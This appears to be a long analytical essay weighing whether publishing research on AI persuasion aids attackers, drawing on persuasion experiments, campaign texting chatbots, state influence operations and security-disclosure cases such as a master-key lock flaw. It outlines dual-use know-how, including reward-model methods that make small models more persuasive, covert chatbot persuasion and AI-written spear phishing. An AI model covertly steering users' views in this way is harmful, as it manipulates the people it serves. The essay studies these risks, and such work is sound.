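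Companies have made their models more persuasive by accident. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers could not tell which change in OpenAI's training was responsible. An attacker who switched to the newer version without reading any research would have gained more than one who kept the old version and adopted the best published strategy.

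The study also describes a way to make a small model more persuasive. With the reward model choosing its replies, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg highlighted this result in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), saying that very small models can become as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of the older GPT-4o but not of the March 2025 version, which reached nearly 12 points. The method also used a large model, because the reward model was a retrained GPT-4o.

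Following the recipe would cost an attacker about £100,000 in participant fees alone, assuming 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each at £12 an hour, a typical rate for online studies. A state propaganda unit could easily afford this and a propaganda firm might, but a lone fraudster could not. The two parts of the study therefore differ greatly with respect to premise 2, because anyone can apply the ranking by adding a sentence to a prompt, but only organisations with a budget and technical staff can use the recipe.

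The reward model may also have found a strategy that nobody has described. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to a reward model. The rest of the gain could come from better-chosen claims, measurement error, or a strategy that people have not noticed. If there is such a strategy, that knowledge is in the reward model rather than the paper.

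### AI against expert persuaders

If AI had discovered powerful new strategies, it should beat skilled people with methods those people don't use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Its four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, none of whom knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional fundraisers. They could prepare and compete for bonuses of £1,000. In the first three experiments, which concerned ten British policy questions, the AI models were instructed to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study.

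The AI outperformed the human persuaders in every comparison. In the first two experiments, it moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points. In the first, the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's, and no individual persuader did better than the AI. In the third, the fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, did 5.9 points worse than the AI.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. A tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments. After coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers estimated that coaching helped by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

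Limiting the AI's message length and speed made a much larger difference. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 59 words and took 110 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' original length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and the coached debaters matched it. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

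The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After controlling for this, the researchers found no reliable difference between AI and people. The AI apparently used a familiar strategy at a volume no person could match, which supports the view that attackers have few new techniques to learn from it.

The researchers changed length and speed together, so their result doesn't show how much each mattered. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation, and they can't say what causes it. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

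### What coaching implies about uptake

The debaters saw the winning strategy at work and practised against it, but could barely use it, probably because they couldn't type fast enough. At 40 words a minute, a 294-word message takes more than seven minutes to type and six take about 44 minutes, while the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A strategy that depends on volume is therefore of little use to someone typing by hand, even with a clear explanation.

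A person with a model can use a published strategy immediately. The fourth experiment illustrates how easily such a strategy can be adapted to a new use. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project, studied behaviour instead of opinions. It found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, while concrete facts about what one person's action achieves worked well. For the fourth experiment, the researchers turned this finding into an instruction for Claude Opus 4.6 and had it ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

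This finding about behaviour is better evidence for premise 1 than the ranking of strategies for changing opinions. Someone who relied on the *Science* study alone would have chosen the wrong strategy for raising money, and few people could have guessed the right one without an experiment. Fraudsters might find this result useful because they want payment rather than agreement. But the participants were giving a small bonus to a well-known charity, which is very different from being asked by a stranger for their savings.

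The coaching result doesn't necessarily apply to every strategy. A swindler can memorise an invented deadline or a convincing cover story in a minute, and doesn't need to type fast to use it. The experts also had less to learn than beginners would. Participants couldn't copy and paste, a rule meant to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real propagandist can paste in prepared text freely.

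Participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. An attacker who uses the information strategy therefore seems to face no penalty for its errors, at least within one conversation. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

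Nobody has shown that attackers are using these findings on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body whose staff worked on the *Science* study, reports little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. Such use would be hard to observe in private chats, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that it is rare.

### How far the reply goes

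The argument that attackers already know the strategies is largely right for opinion change by text. The strategies were known, models apply them on request, and publishing the best one added about two points. This keeps the stakes low, but under the formula it favours publication only if attackers were more likely than defenders to have the knowledge already.

Attackers plausibly know more than defenders about persuasion strategies in fraud, since a fraudster tries out his script every day while most of his targets hear it only once. Such a lead is less plausible for propaganda on a large platform, because the platform's owner employs researchers and can examine millions of posts.

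The tests by Kowal and colleagues are a clearer example of such an imbalance. An attacker could learn whether a chatbot would argue for terrorism by asking it, so the published results told attackers little. The developers either did not know about the problem or had not acted on it. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the tests, disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its overview *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that all three companies' newer models made far fewer attempts to argue for such things. The companies might have made these changes anyway, and Google's improvement did not last, as Gemini 3 Pro showed.

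The reply is also weaker for some attackers than for others. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors" when judging what attackers already know. A state propaganda unit may have run its own experiments, but a small propaganda firm probably has not. The firm would not learn from a catalogue of techniques that deep canvassing by a model works worse than no strategy at all. The ranking is therefore new to this firm, even though every technique in it was already known. The firm's gain is still limited, because the basic instruction already provides most of the effect.

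The claim that attackers already know the strategies could also stop being true. The 2026 experiments told models that their developers had not trained specifically to persuade to follow a known strategy, so they did not search for new ones. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their 2025 reward model as a lower limit on what the method can do, because it chose only among replies written under the same instruction and never between strategies. A stronger version might find strategies that no catalogue lists.

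One sign of a new strategy would be a model that persuades people much more than its number of claims predicts. In the 2026 data, the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion was roughly the same for AI and human persuaders. A team that worked out how such a model persuades people could not defend publishing the strategy by arguing that attackers already knew it.

### "Someone else will publish it"

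Researchers who accept that their result is new can still argue that another team will soon publish it. In 2019, for example, after OpenAI released GPT-2 only in part, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released their copy. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, and that the partial release was therefore pointless. But releasing their copy saved any such attacker the work of rebuilding the model.

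Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, excludes both this argument and the related one that a paper adds little to the existing literature. Read strictly, the rule means that researchers who argue that attackers already know the strategies may count what attackers would discover for themselves or learn from one another, but not what attackers would read in other papers.

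A hypothetical example illustrates the reasoning behind the rule. Suppose ten teams have the same finding, and each has an independent 30% chance of publishing it within a year. If one team withholds it, the chance that the other nine also stay silent is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. If a funder's policy instead lowers each team's chance of publishing to 3%, the chance that the finding stays private for the year is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The earlier objection is therefore correct that a lone team achieves almost nothing by withholding its paper, but restraint by all ten would usually work.

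Another objection is that the rule treats past and future papers alike. Today's researchers cannot withdraw the *Science* study or SemEval's list, so a team that ignores them will overestimate the harm its own paper can do. It seems more sensible to count what is already published and exclude only predictions about what others will publish. Even then, the "boiling frog" problem described earlier remains.

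The answer also depends on how a researcher describes the decision. Someone might want the whole field to publish experiments on persuasion but not instructions for training persuasive models, and the *Science* study fits both descriptions. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a whole family of methods helps only partly, because the researcher still has to decide which family the paper belongs to.

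The most serious objection to withholding findings is that AI companies, advertisers and intelligence services can run the same experiments and keep the results to themselves. If academics all withheld their findings, these organisations would still have theirs, and the public would know less about what they can do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) worry that persuasive AI will concentrate influence in this way. A company that controls the best models could tilt a public dispute by deciding which positions those models can be used to promote. Academics would not prevent this by withholding their findings, and doing so would make it harder to notice.

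These objections are weaker against a rule that an institution sets for its own researchers and limits to the most dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts of persuasive conversations with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with their effect on the listener could help someone train a persuasive model. For the 2026 study they released their analysis code, the data needed to reproduce the results and 24 example conversations, but withheld the rest. Labelled conversations would also be the most expensive part for an attacker to replace.

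## Whether attackers are held back by discovery or by deployment

Premise 3 of the arms-race objection is that discovery holds attackers back, meaning they have too few strategies that work. The competing view is that deployment holds them back, because they struggle to get a strategy in front of people who pay attention, at a bearable cost and before anyone stops them. Simon holds this competing view. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks attention is hard to win.

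### Four factors

The influence of a campaign is roughly a product of four factors:

influence = people reached × share who engage × effect on each × persistence

Reach is the number of people who receive the message, and engagement is the share of them who read it or reply. Effect is how much the message changes their views compared with similar people who never saw it. Persistence is the share of that effect that remains when it matters, for example on election day. Suppose a propagandist reaches 100,000 people, 2% engage, the message changes the views of 10% of those, and half of the changes last. The propagandist has then changed 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 100 minds.

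When factors are multiplied together, a 10% improvement in any of them raises the total by 10%, so the smallest factor isn't necessarily the bottleneck. But factors differ in how easily they can be improved and how much room they have to improve. The bottleneck is therefore best defined as the factor that an attacker could improve most easily.

A published strategy is free to read, but it offers a single improvement of limited size, so the effect on each person is not always the bottleneck. The strategy's value depends on what the attacker would have paid for the same gain elsewhere. A strategy that is 20% stronger is worth as much as 20% more outreach, which is a lot of money for a government that reaches millions of people and almost nothing for someone whose posts only his friends read.

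The product also assumes that improving one factor doesn't affect the others, which may be wrong. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had paid survey participants discuss policy with chatbots. In the first of their two experiments, the median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant. Paid participants have a reason to keep reading that voters lack. Packing a conversation with facts might therefore persuade the voters who stay but drive others away, and experiments of this kind cannot measure how many would leave.

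Making persuasion last is hard for every persuader, and chatbots seem to be no better at it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, a little over half their original size. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. An attacker who wants to influence a vote has to reach people shortly before it or repeatedly, and either makes deployment harder.

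People who change their minds could also pass the message on, which would extend its reach without more work by the attacker. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model. Models that argued for the theory made people believe it more but had little effect on the mock social media posts people wrote afterwards, while models that argued against it had a large effect on the posts. If people behave the same way with real posts, those who spread conspiracy theories get little help from the people they convince.

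### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a persuader can achieve once it has an audience. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

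Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's views are, which lets researchers compare results from different scales.) On a two-answer policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

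This is better evidence about deployment than any laboratory study, because the participants chose what to talk about. But the result has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for premise 3. The policy may seldom have come up, in which case the covert chatbot had its users' attention in general but not for its argument. Or the policy may have come up often enough, but covert arguments persuade poorly. In that case the chatbot lacked a good strategy, and anyone who discovered one could gain up to 20 points.

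An experiment with biased writing assistants favours the first explanation. Researchers from Cornell and other universities asked 2,500 people to consult an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking, and the participants' views moved towards the position built into the AI (UNN, *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*). These participants had to work on the topic, whereas Kalla's could ignore it, so covert bias may work well once a person is thinking about the issue. The comparison is loose because the two studies also differ in their topics and duration.

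*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) fits the second explanation better. It reports that models shifted people's views when instructed to argue for a side. The researchers found no effect when the models merely discussed the topic with whatever leaning they already had. The persuasive effect seems to depend largely on open advocacy. However, an unintended leaning is not the same as a deliberate covert strategy, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

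An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that persuaders have always had too little time to interact with people personally, and that AI could change opinions greatly without superhuman skill if people spend a lot of time with it. In Kalla's study, eight weeks with a chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinions. But the essay compares AI with friends and partners, whose influence rests on affection and trust, and people may not feel either for a chatbot after two months.

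### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues start from the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. Campaigns have to pay for advertising, phone banks and door-knocking to get their message to people.

In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign videos and advertisements. Chen and colleagues then simulated a campaign that had to find its own audience. They estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods, but they add that campaigns can expand ordinary methods far more easily. A campaign can buy airtime to show an advertisement to another million people, but it can't buy conversations with them.

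The effect size used in this estimate is already out of date. In the 2025 study, a chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 points. In the 2026 study, newer models raised it by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. If nothing else changed, an effect about 50% larger would cut the cost per persuaded voter to between $32 and $49. That saving would come from general progress in AI, even if nobody published a strategy.

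The 2026 study also gives reason to doubt that the best published strategy helps attackers much. Chen, Kalla and Le used the exact wording of the instruction that had done best in the *Science* study, which was to supply facts. Averaged over four models, it made no clear difference compared with a plain instruction. The effect was 19.6 points against 21.0 for the plain instruction on immigration, and 13.9 against 13.3 on the minimum wage. With GPT-4.1, the published instruction reduced the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so an attacker using that model would have done better with the plain one.

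The choice of model mattered about as much as a good strategy might. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 moved answers by 22.4 points, 19% more than Grok 4's 18.8. Attackers can find such differences only by testing, and the results may not hold for the next release. Being able to test is therefore more valuable than any one finding, and most attackers who can afford tests can already get their messages to some people.

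### Chatbots that text voters

Some American campaigns tried persuasive chatbots on real voters before the November 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a chatbot texts a voter, answers questions from material the campaign supplies, and sends the campaign a record of the conversation. Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2% of texts). The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations (1.7%).

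These were ordinary campaigns, not run by attackers, but their figures show how few people answer a stranger. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who do reply keep talking for at least an hour.

The following calculation uses these figures as an illustration, not an estimate of what Vector achieved. The assumptions are that the 35,000 conversations were with different people, that each had the same effect as Kalla's open conversation (21 points), that a stronger strategy doesn't change how many people reply, and that extra repliers are as easy to persuade as the first ones. The calculation leaves out persistence, which would shrink every result by the same proportion. Under these assumptions, 35,000 × 0.21 = 7,350 people change their answer.

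| Change | Conversations | Changed answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35,000 | 7,350 | – |
| Strategy 20% stronger | 35,000 | 8,820 | 1,470 |
| Reply rate of 1.7%, as in Parsi's campaign | 51,000 | 10,710 | 3,360 |
| Twice as many replies | 70,000 | 14,700 | 7,350 |

The table compares a strategy that is 20% stronger with a 100% increase in replies. The same percentage gain in either would have the same effect, adding 1,470 at 20% and 7,350 at 100%, so the comparison is informative only because the two gains in the table are not equally hard to get. In the *Science* study, even the best instruction beat the basic one by only 27%. Reply rates already differ by nearly half between these two operations, although Vector may have texted some people several times, which would make its rate look lower than it was.

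The example also gives a rough dollar value for a published strategy. At the estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, getting 1,470 extra changed answers without the strategy would cost between $71,000 and $109,000. For an operation of Parsi's size, the same strategy would add about 17 changed answers, worth between $800 and $1,250. The difference in value comes entirely from deployment.

The 21 points are probably an overestimate. Kalla's participants had joined a study, while many voters who reply to a political text may already agree with the candidate, and some of the chatbots only listened. People who change their answers also may not change their votes. In earlier experiments on political action by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots made people 19.7 points more likely to sign real petitions, but the effects on attitudes were not correlated with the effects on behavior.

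An attacker who posts ordinary messages needs people only to read them, not to reply. In the *Science* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. If 1.2% of people will hold a conversation, a plain message has a larger total effect once about 1.8% read it properly. This may be why most influence operations still rely on posts, and that reliance limits how much the laboratory results for conversations apply to them.

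One detail of the midterms supports premise 3. Santalucia says that Vector, a professional firm with access to millions of phones, trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, which ranked below a basic instruction to persuade in the *Science* study. Vector may have had good reasons, such as learning what voters care about, or the ranking may not apply to text messages. Still, a group that can reach many people doesn't necessarily have the best available strategy.

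### Advertisements made with AI

Spending on AI-made political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in the 2026 midterms, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, as KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports, and many of them lost.

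Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, treats this as evidence that AI persuasion fails outside the laboratory. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The argument is weak because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements, and they might have lost by more. Ordinary advertisements also have very small effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A polling error of four points would hide an effect of that size.

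The advertisements are also evidence against the view that attention is the bottleneck. The campaigns had bought their audience, so if the advertisements failed, it was because they didn't change minds. Strategists blamed the content. Many of the advertisements showed absurd scenes, such as an opponent inside a Trojan horse, and the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told NPR that advertisements that work are often true stories told by real people. By the earlier rule, a strategy that made all the advertisements 20% more effective would have been worth about $37 million of extra airtime, if they had any effect to begin with.

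### State influence operations

Covert operations by governments more often fail to find an audience. CNA reports that Russia, Iran and others tried to sway voters in the midterms, and that US intelligence agencies judged these efforts minimal overall. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that an operation must first reach people, and that most small ones probably never do.

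AI developers see a different part of the same operations, because the operators use the developers' chatbots. OpenAI has published reports on these operations since 2024. Its first report graded five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (activity that provokes a political response or violence). As Tadepalli notes, none scored above 2. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

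A propagandist who has to write his own replies clearly lacks an audience. Platforms may have removed or hidden his accounts, which is a problem of deployment. Or his posts may have been too dull to share, in which case knowing how to write a post that people share would have helped him. The share and reply counts in a threat report don't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence is also biased towards failures. Developers and researchers can report only the operations they detect, and a successful one would probably look like ordinary opinion. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may have gone unnoticed and that targets have an incentive to keep quiet. Some operators may also care less about changing votes than about spreading distrust, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind on a particular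 issue.

### Where a better strategy is worth more

Campaigns that can pay for an audience also seem to consider discovery worth paying for. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run for their own use in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which ones. A campaign could therefore gain by testing its advertisements before buying airtime.

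This supports premise 3 for wealthy attackers, but it counts against the value of publications. If general theories seldom predict what will work in a particular contest, a paper that reports a general strategy is a poor substitute for a test. Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that the gains go mainly to campaigns rich enough to show the winning advertisement widely. A more persuasive message has more effect when more people see it, so knowledge increases the lead of those who already have an audience.

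Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* extends the argument that discovery holds attackers back. It argues that many strategies work only after someone has found the right version for the right target, and that people never have enough data to do this, but an AI system with records of millions of conversations would. If so, today's catalogues are a poor guide to how strong persuasion could become. The best evidence against this so far is that personalisation added little in the *Science* study, though those models knew only basic facts about each listener and had no record of how millions of similar people had responded.

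A fraudster needs to reach far fewer people than a propagandist, because the money from a single victim can cover months of work. It also hardly matters how long the persuasion lasts, since a victim who regrets a transfer an hour later has still lost the money. Most of what a fraudster can improve is therefore the effect on each person, which makes premise 3 more plausible for fraud than for propaganda.

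Even so, fraudsters may be short of labour rather than strategies. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. An ordinary mass email got 12% of recipients to click on a link. Spear phishing emails, which are tailored to one person, got 54%, both when human experts wrote them and when an AI system gathered the personal details and wrote the text by itself. Tailoring was an old strategy that worked as well when humans did it, but AI reduced the labour enough for attackers to use it on everyone.

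The sample was small, and the study measured clicks rather than payments. But the result suggests that the objection about cost fits fraud better than the objection about new strategies. A working tool that researches each victim and writes to them would help a fraudster more than a paper on why tailored messages work.

Local politics is another case where a small audience might be enough. *Tailored Truths* (2025) points out that cheap persuasion brings contests such as council elections within the reach of small groups, and that turnout in them is only around 15%. But low turnout also means that most of the people an attacker persuades won't vote. Suppose a town has 20,000 eligible voters, of whom 3,000 vote. If an attacker texts all 20,000, with Vector's reply rate and the same 21 points, about 49 people change their answer, and about seven of them vote if they are typical of the town.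 That could decide a very close election, but a small town mainly reduces what the attacker has to spend and doesn't make people more likely to reply.

### Companies that already have an audience

Chat services don't have these difficulties in finding people. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study cites an estimate that six of the largest services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Kalla's effect of 1 point looks negligible in an experiment, but if a company achieved it by covertly slanting all conversations on these services, about 1.2 million answers would change, more than 160 times the figure in the texting example.

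For such a company, a stronger strategy is the cheapest improvement left, so it is held back by discovery rather than deployment. But it can run its own experiments, so publication isn't especially dangerous in this case. This means premise 3 holds for such a company and premise 1 probably fails.

The more worrying attacker is someone who gains influence over a service but lacks its research staff, such as an owner with a political cause or an employee who can edit a chatbot's instructions. Such a person may need to change very little. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes how researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute rebuilt a feature in which X's chatbot Grok explains posts. Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at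 a time and traced the imbalance to one that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

The same researchers simulated networks of users and found that small shifts of this kind could accumulate and move opinion across a community. The networks came from real data, but the changes of opinion were simulated, so the size of the effect on people remains unknown. Still, a person who can add one sentence to such a service could immediately use a published strategy on an enormous audience.

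Users also bring decisions to a chatbot, which gives it an advantage over a propagandist. Kalla's covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, but a chatbot that promotes products can detect when a user is about to choose. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), for example, people picked a book without knowing that some were sponsored. Elections create a similar opportunity when users ask which candidate suits them.

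In the midterms, ChatGPT seems to have rarely used that moment to favor a candidate. According to CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), Princeton researchers had users in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts. When asked before the election whom to vote for, it named a preferred candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. When asked about a week after the election whom people should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616. It cited an official source of voting information in 78% of these answers before the election and in none afterwards. Whatever the cause, a service with a vast audience changed how it handled voting advice within weeks.

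### Strategies for winning attention

The contrast between discovery and deployment does not hold for strategies that get people to engage. A strategy can change whether people reply to a text message, for example. Someone could discover an opening line that doubles replies, or a natural way to turn a conversation about recipes towards taxes. In the texting example, the opening line would add 7,350 changed answers, five times as many as a 20% stronger argument would add. Premise 3 would then hold because attention is scarce.

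Related research already exists on how to get strangers to engage. The project that trained models on Brexit data rewarded posts for attracting engagement, and advertisers have tested subject lines and headlines for decades. Researchers on AI persuasion have had less reason to study this, because they pay their participants to listen. Scientists would learn more about real influence from a field experiment on how to get strangers to start talking than from another ranking of arguments, but a propagandist would also find it more useful.

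Such a strategy might lose its value quickly. Voters have limited time for texts from strangers, and if every campaign used the same opening line, they would soon learn to ignore it. The first attackers to use it would gain the most. A covert way of persuading people who are already talking to a chatbot might last longer, because there would be no unfamiliar message to make them suspicious. Kalla's open conversation moved answers by 20 points more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did. A team that learned how to close that gap would have a much stronger reason to withhold its method than any team discussed so far.

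## Who reads a published strategy and who must act on it

According to premise 4, defenders gain less from a publication than attackers do, or gain later. The usual argument for this is that propagandists have a reason to follow research on persuasion, while most of the people they target will never hear of it. This argument combines three asymmetries that can occur separately. First, attackers may pay more attention to research than their targets do. Second, defenders have to protect everyone, while attackers need only some successes. Third, people can use a strategy at once but learn to resist it slowly.

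### Attention, coverage and timing

Attackers gain more than their targets from each hour spent reading about a persuasion strategy because they can reuse what they learn. A fraudster who studies a paper for five hours and then makes 1,000 calls has spent 18 seconds reading for each call. A pensioner who receives two such calls a year would have to spend the same five hours preparing for two conversations, and the paper might not cover either of them. It makes sense for her to ignore the research, however clear it is.

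The advantage disappears when someone reads the research on the target's behalf. Five hours of reading by a bank's fraud team can help protect millions of customers, and one reader may be enough. Professional persuaders also don't follow research as closely as the objection assumes. Vector Political, which chose deep canvassing for its chatbot, either missed the *Science* study's ranking or disagreed with it.

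The share of the public that a warning protects matters most in fraud. If 1% of the people a fraudster calls send him money, 1,000 calls bring him ten victims. A warning that protects half of the public cuts this to five, but he can get back to ten with another 1,000 calls, which cost very little if a machine makes them. Partial protection hurts a propagandist more, because he wants to shift national opinion and can't replace the people he fails to persuade.

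Calling many people can also work against the attacker, if one alert person is enough to expose him. If each person he calls has a 1% chance of recognising the script and reporting him, his chance of making 300 calls without a report is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reports are useful only if a bank or telephone company acts on them.

Timing favours attackers when a strategy is new, because anyone can add a sentence to a prompt on the day a paper appears, while a school may need years to change its curriculum. It favours defenders when they receive the finding first. It can also favour defenders when attackers have long used the strategy, because publication gives attackers nothing new and lets defenders start preparing.

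### Why disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders

Computer security has a procedure that removes most of these disadvantages. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and the public some weeks later. Only a few of the maker's engineers have to read the report, and automatic updates deliver their fix to customers who never knew they were at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers are fairly likely to find a flaw without help, because new flaws appear constantly and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Keeping a flaw secret therefore achieves less than keeping a discovery secret.

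The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted software with land mines. When programmers publish their code, outsiders find mistakes and the programmers correct them. An army that published the location of its mines would help its enemy and learn little in return. Whether openness improves security depends on what defenders can do with outsiders' responses.

AI researchers have sometimes borrowed the case for openness without checking whether these conditions hold. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first thought models like GPT-2 were not dangerous, so he criticised OpenAI for delaying its release. He later accepted that such models were dangerous when he defended the immediate release of his own team's model. He argued, by analogy with computer security, that the danger was a reason for openness. But software manufacturers can fix a disclosed flaw by sending users an update,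 and no one can do this for people whom a machine-written article might mislead.

Even with software, publishing a flaw can fail to protect people if they don't install the repair. In January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, presents it as the kind of example that supporters of secrecy use, because its author might not have written it without the public information about the flaw. Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier, but many server owners had not installed it, so attackers had the benefit of publication while those servers were still unprotected.

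### The master-key case

The security researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in master-keyed locks that no manufacturer could repair remotely. In many offices and apartment blocks, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens all of them. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) warned that a tenant could make the master key with a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys, usually in fewer than 50 tries, which could be spread over several visits. The method left no trace. A writer on lock security gave instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key.

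Defenders were poorly placed to respond, because building managers seldom read cryptography research and a single dishonest tenant, past or present, put every door at risk. Besides replacing the whole system, Blaze suggested partial remedies, such as a separate master system for each floor so that one key could not open the entire building. He was sceptical of locks whose blank keys were officially restricted, since other suppliers often sold the blanks anyway.

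In autumn 2002 he began circulating the details privately among locksmiths, police and security specialists. By January he had evidence that criminals were passing them around too, and he decided that a public warning would do more good than harm.

Blaze's *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) describes the angry letters locksmiths sent him after *The New York Times* reported the story. Most complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Both complaints could be true, though Blaze dismisses them as contradictory. Professional burglars may have known the method for decades while a tenant with a grudge had never heard of it. Publication would then have helped the tenant, who had access and could follow instructions but would probably not have worked out the method himself.

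The strongest argument for publishing was that the people who knew about the flaw had done nothing about it. Blaze had heard that the lock industry had kept it quiet for over half a century, and Schneier says it was more than a century. Locks that resisted the method existed throughout, but few customers bought them because nobody had told customers why they should. Schneier also argues that some customers would have done without master keys if they had understood the risk.

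A landlord who learned of the flaw after installing 500 locks therefore faced a large bill, while one who was about to buy locks could choose a different design. Publication may have increased burglary in the short term and reduced it later. Neither Blaze nor Schneier gives burglary figures that would show which effect was larger.

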